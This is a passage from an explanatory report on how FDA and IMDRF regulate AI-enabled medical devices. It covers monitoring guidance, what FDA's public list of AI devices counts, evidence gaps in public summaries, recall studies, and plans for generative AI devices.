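The international principles have added less. IMDRF's consultation draft of July 2024 was identical to the 2021 text, according to *IMDRF publishes AI/ML guiding principles echoing US, UK, Canadian regulators* (Al-Faruque, 2024). *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) describes the final version of January 2025 as still "practically identical". Apart from external validation and overreliance, the notable additions concern generative AI and telling users about the scope and timing of updates. Makers of generative devices may build on another company's general-purpose model, whose training data they did not choose.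 IMDRF calls its principles a "call to action" to standards bodies, so more than three years after the original text, the regulators were still asking others to supply the detail.

The 2026 draft framework comes closer to practical instructions. It covers a device's planning, data collection, model building, validation, deployment and withdrawal, and links each stage to the principles and to published standards. But IMDRF states that the framework is neither regulation nor guidance.

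The principles probably matter most when FDA reviews a device and can question the maker's evidence. They are not binding, but the law firm King & Spalding expects reviewers to look for consistency with them. Michelle Tarver, the director of FDA's device center, went further in April 2026, saying that makers are required to train AI algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients, according to MedTech Dive (2026). If reviewers treat this principle as a requirement, it has more force than its text suggests, but developers can't tell from the text how strictly reviewers will apply it.

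### Transparency and monitoring since 2021

The three regulators returned to transparency in June 2024 with further joint principles, published in MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024). They recommend that makers clearly communicate a device's intended use, performance and limitations, and treat its logic and explainability as aspects of transparency. Solaiman objects that the regulators mention informed decisions without connecting them to informed consent, the patient's right to understand and agree to treatment. A patient may not know that software read the scan, even if the radiologist knows the product's limitations well.

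FDA gave fuller advice in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft covers the evidence on data, risk and performance that a manufacturer should submit before selling a device. It also recommends a plan for monitoring the device once it is on sale, because a model's performance can be particularly sensitive to changes in its input.

The guidance is not yet final. FDA missed its September 2024 target for publishing even the draft, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The agency put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026. It then made the final version a top priority for fiscal 2027, Taylor reported in October in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). Staff cuts in 2025 affected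 FDA's experts in AI and digital health, although the agency reinstated some of them.

Monitoring has proved the hardest of the five parts. A device's performance can drift after sale because patients, equipment or clinical practice change. Suppose a hospital buys a new CT scanner and the share of scans that its stroke software flags rises from 10% to 14%. The maker can detect that change from the software's inputs and outputs alone. Finding out whether the extra alerts are correct requires comparing them with the patients' eventual diagnoses, which the hospital holds and the maker usually does not. Commenters had raised this sort of problem before the Action Plan, asking what reference data to use, how to divide the oversight, and how much data to send FDA and how often.

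FDA hoped the voluntary pilots would help it build a framework for collecting and checking such measurements. In September 2025 it was still asking the public for basic information. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which builds on the Digital Health Advisory Committee's meeting of November 2024, FDA asked which measures makers use, where their data come from, what triggers a closer look, and how users' behavior affects performance over time. It was most interested in methods already in use at scale. It acknowledged that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behavior in changing conditions. It also stated that the request was not guidance and proposed no change of policy, so after more than four years commenters still did not have the clarity they had asked for.

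In the meantime, FDA relies heavily on reports of adverse events and malfunctions. Solaiman describes research on the agency's database of these reports, in which more than 90% of the reports on AI devices were labeled "malfunction", making it hard to tell how serious the problem was. Many also lacked important data.

It is unclear whether FDA has the legal power to demand more. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that FDA identify the changes in law it would need to oversee AI devices as it thinks best, and report them to Congress. FDA agreed, and GAO lists the recommendation as partially addressed. The assessment that Congress later required covers only devices already in use and was due within 90 days of the passage of FDA's fiscal 2026 appropriations. The Congressional Research Service notes that some stakeholders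 consider FDA's existing powers sufficient. In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, FDA wrote that it would use its current authorities while exploring options that may require new ones.

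## What FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices counts

In September 2021, eight months after the Action Plan, FDA published a list of AI-enabled devices that companies can legally sell in the United States. It said it wanted to "increase transparency" about the devices and its own work on them. FDA had not previously identified these devices as a group, so outsiders had to find them one by one. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, recalls that his institute did this and shared its database with FDA, which later cited the institute as a source.

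Each entry has six fields: the date of FDA's decision, the submission number, the device's name, the company, the specialty panel that led the review, and a product code for the type of device. The submission number links to FDA's record of the device, which usually includes a public summary. No field covers what the AI does, which patients it is for, or whether the device has a change plan. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) reports that only two device names mention such a plan, although Dabek and colleagues had found 43 plans by reading the records.

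### How FDA finds the devices

FDA compiles the list from devices it has already authorized. For the first version, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices*, staff searched the agency's public information, other published sources and manufacturers' materials. According to the current page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA identifies devices primarily by looking for AI-related terms from an FDA glossary in their public summaries or classifications. If FDA has not published a device's summary by the time it collects the data, it leaves the device for a later update.

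FDA states that the list is "not a comprehensive resource" and has given a similar warning since the list's launch. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, one of several studies based on the list, notes that the method can miss devices whose filings do not describe the AI prominently.

### Growth, specialties and routes to market

The list had 343 entries at launch. FDA added 171 devices in October 2023, bringing the total to 691. The total reached 950 in August 2024, 1,247 in July 2025 and 1,614 on 4 September 2026, the latest update as of mid-October.

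Alshahrani analyzed all 1,614 entries on the list. FDA authorized 18 of the listed devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025, with the yearly number growing about 35% a year on average. It authorized 181 in the first half of 2026, slightly more than the 176 in the same period of 2025, but late summaries may still raise the 2026 figure.

| Lead review panel | Entries | Share of list | 510(k) | De Novo or premarket approval |
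|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 1,230 | 76.2% | 1,212 | 18 |
| Cardiovascular | 154 | 9.5% | 144 | 10 |
| Neurology | 73 | 4.5% | 69 | 4 |
| Anesthesiology | 30 | 1.9% | 26 | 4 |
| Gastroenterology-urology | 27 | 1.7% | 25 | 2 |
| Hematology | 22 | 1.4% | 22 | 0 |
| Twelve other panels | 78 | 4.8% | 55 | 23 |
| **All** | **1,614** | **100%** | **1,553 (96.2%)** | **61 (3.8%)** |

The panel listed for a device is the one that reviewed it, and its specialty may differ from that of the device's users. For example, Caption Guidance, the heart ultrasound software with an early change plan, is listed under radiology. Radiology's share peaked at 86% in 2020–2022 and has been 77% since then, as FDA has added more sleep tests, surgical navigation systems and polyp detectors to the list.

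Radiology devices rarely need a De Novo grant or premarket approval. Alshahrani suggests this is because radiology has had AI devices for longer and so has more predicates. In 2018, a single De Novo grant for software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blocked artery created a product code that 85 later clearances have used.

About a quarter of the entries (399) are under product codes for imaging equipment, such as ultrasound machines and CT and MRI scanners. In these products, AI typically reduces noise, reconstructs the image or helps position the patient. FDA lists a scanner with one such feature as an AI-enabled device, just as it lists software that detects strokes.

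### Four hard cases

FDA calls a device "AI-enabled" if it has at least one AI software function. Whether a product adds to the count depends on how FDA applies this definition and how it keeps its records.

The earliest radiology entry is a system for detecting suspicious areas on mammograms, which FDA authorized in 1998. FDA added it retrospectively, as it did every other entry that predates the list. Such additions lengthen the list without any new product reaching the market, so the difference in length between two versions is not the number of devices FDA authorized in between. The effect is small for recent years: *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* (Golshani and Joseph, 2026) counted 331 authorizations for 2025, and Alshahrani counted 335 in a later version of the list. Counts for the early years are less certain. Only 42 entries date from before 2016, and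 FDA had to find them in documents whose writers had no reason to label a product as AI.

Clark and colleagues compared marketing with public FDA summaries for 119 software-heavy devices that FDA cleared between November 2021 and March 2022. The marketing and summaries agreed for 96 devices. For 15 others, or 12.6% of the total, the company's website used AI-related language although neither the summary nor FDA's list identified the device as AI. The marketing of the remaining eight only hinted at AI, with words such as "smart". The maker of NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system that measures blood flow in the brain, advertised "cutting-edge AI and advanced robotics", but the device's FDA summary mentioned only an algorithm, and Clark and colleagues did not find it on the list.

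If all 15 devices use AI, FDA's list is missing a substantial number of products. In the same sample, the summary and marketing both pointed to AI for only 44 devices. But Clark and colleagues could not inspect the software, and some companies may have exaggerated. The researchers also counted "algorithm" as AI-related language, although ordinary software uses algorithms too. Their comparison is good evidence that buyers and FDA's readers get different descriptions of the same product, but weaker evidence of how many AI devices the list omits.

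FDA makes one entry for each authorization, so a newly authorized version of a listed device gets its own entry. Caption Guidance has three entries from 2020 alone, one for its De Novo grant and two for later clearances. Aidoc has 35 entries under six product names, mostly because it obtained separate clearances for its triage software to flag different findings. Alshahrani merged entries with the same maker and product name, which reduced the 1,614 authorizations to 1,195 devices. That figure is approximate, and merging by name can hide differences, since software that flags rib fractures does a different job from software that flags a brain hemorrhage. A single entry can also cover several models, such as the March 2021 entry for four models of Siemens MRI scanner.

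If a maker releases an update under its change plan, the update gets no entry on the list, but a competitor that files a new 510(k) for a similar update gets one. If these plans become common, the list could grow more slowly even if makers update their products more often.

FDA's list omits software that needs no authorization, however many people use it. Since 2024, a generative AI feature has given wellness recommendations to buyers of Dexcom's over-the-counter glucose sensors. Dexcom said the feature did not require a premarket submission, MedTech Dive reported. The list also omits decision support software that the Cures Act excludes from the definition of a device. If FDA had granted the recent petition to exempt computer-aided detection software from 510(k) review, new products of that type would have stopped appearing on the list too.

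The 1,614 entries are therefore best understood as FDA decisions on devices whose public documents identify them as AI. No simple correction can convert that number into a count of medical AI products, because some errors inflate it and others reduce it. The number also doesn't show how many hospitals use the devices.

### What the public summaries reveal

The list has been more useful as a starting point for research, because each entry leads to a public summary. In 2021, before the list existed, Wu and colleagues examined 130 devices and found that companies had mostly tested them on past data, often from a single site. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) audited the 691 devices that FDA had authorized by July 2023. They recorded the testing information in each summary, then searched for publications,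 adverse events and recalls.

| Information in the public summary | Devices (of 691) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 368 | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 323 | 46.7% |
| Sensitivity | 166 | 24.0% |
| Location of test sites | 127 | 18.4% |
| Assessment of bias | 60 | 8.7% |
| Demographic characteristics of participants | 31 | 4.5% |

Only six devices had a randomized clinical trial in their summaries, and three reported patient outcomes, such as survival. Some gaps matter little, such as a missing sensitivity figure for a scanner feature that reduces image noise. But such a feature could still work less well in some patients than in others, so the lack of demographic data is harder to excuse.

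The share of devices with a reported bias assessment rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% from 2021 onward, but the share with reported safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

FDA states on the list's page that the summaries "do not include most of the information that may be submitted" in an application, and that every listed device met its premarket requirements. An audit of summaries therefore cannot establish that a company failed to run a study or that FDA failed to ask for one. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limit but expect the summaries to contain most of the data on safety and efficacy. That expectation is hard to reconcile with FDA's statement, and outsiders cannot determine which is right without the confidential files.

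FDA's reviewers can see confidential files that the public cannot, but this is a better defense of the reviewers than of the public summaries. A hospital choosing between two stroke detectors cannot see those files. If a summary omits the patients' ages and the number of test sites, the hospital has to ask the company or do its own testing. Some of the missing evidence probably does not exist, since a 510(k) does not require a prospective study in people.

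Researchers have also looked for evidence outside FDA's records. Lin and colleagues found peer-reviewed research on 272 of the 691 devices (39.4%). In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues searched a trial registry and the medical literature for 1,357 devices. They linked 34 devices to registered prospective trials and 12 to peer-reviewed publications. Three devices had been tested on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

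The two teams must have counted different things to arrive at 272 publications and 12. Lin and colleagues accepted any article that analyzed a device's performance, while the smaller number probably covers only publications from registered trials. Many listed devices therefore have some published research, but very few have published evidence that patients do better. The lack of such evidence may be acceptable for a scanner feature that shortens an examination, but it is a serious problem for software that changes which patients a doctor treats first.

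### Recalls

Recalls might show whether thin evidence leads to problems later. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 listed devices with FDA's recall database. Sixty devices, or 6.3%, had a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate earlier research reported for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the specialty.

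However, a recall applies to the whole device, and the AI may have nothing to do with it. Lin and colleagues list recalls for a probe handle that could crack and for lubricating grease that could leave marks on images of the head. Because many entries on FDA's list are scanners, a study of recalled "AI devices" partly measures hardware problems.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall. The recall rate was 12.1% for products that combine software with hardware and 2.1% for standalone software. It was also higher for devices without a clinical performance study (7.8%) than for devices with one (2.6%).

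That second difference shrank once the researchers adjusted for hardware and other features. For a typical radiology product with hardware and no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study (uncertainty range 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%). The two ranges mostly overlap. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so their stronger result may partly reflect the difference between scanners and standalone software. A link between missing clinical studies and recalls is plausible, but the evidence is still weak.

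### Generative AI and the missing tag

A spokesperson for FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that FDA had not authorized any generative AI device by September 2026, but Lin and colleagues classed two of their 691 devices as generative. They may be using different definitions. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper describes generative AI as models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce synthetic content, including images (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Read literally, that could cover software that uses deep learning to turn a noisy scan into a clean one, and FDA has authorized many such products. FDA evidently means something narrower, such as software that writes a radiology report.

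Several products of the narrower kind are headed to market. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners have tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. FDA has given these tools breakthrough designation, which speeds development and review but does not permit sale. Other products can reach patients without authorization through the FDA pilot that waives premarket requirements for selected digital health devices. One participant is Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioral therapy by phone.

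In the discussion paper, FDA considers testing generative devices somewhat as physicians are tested. A device would first take standard benchmarks of its clinical knowledge and safety, and the maker would then confirm its performance with real patient data or under supervision. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks this essentially describes the verification and validation that device makers already do. FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward, a trade Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to make in practice. Reuter (2026) reported in November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that patients, providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments.

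FDA has also said it will explore ways to tag listed devices that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. By mid-October 2026, however, the list still had only its original six fields. Such a tag would cover more than generative AI, because developers can also build ordinary detectors on foundation models. FDA encourages companies to mention foundation models in their public summaries but does not require it. Unless that changes, a tag based on the summaries would miss devices for the same reason the list does now.
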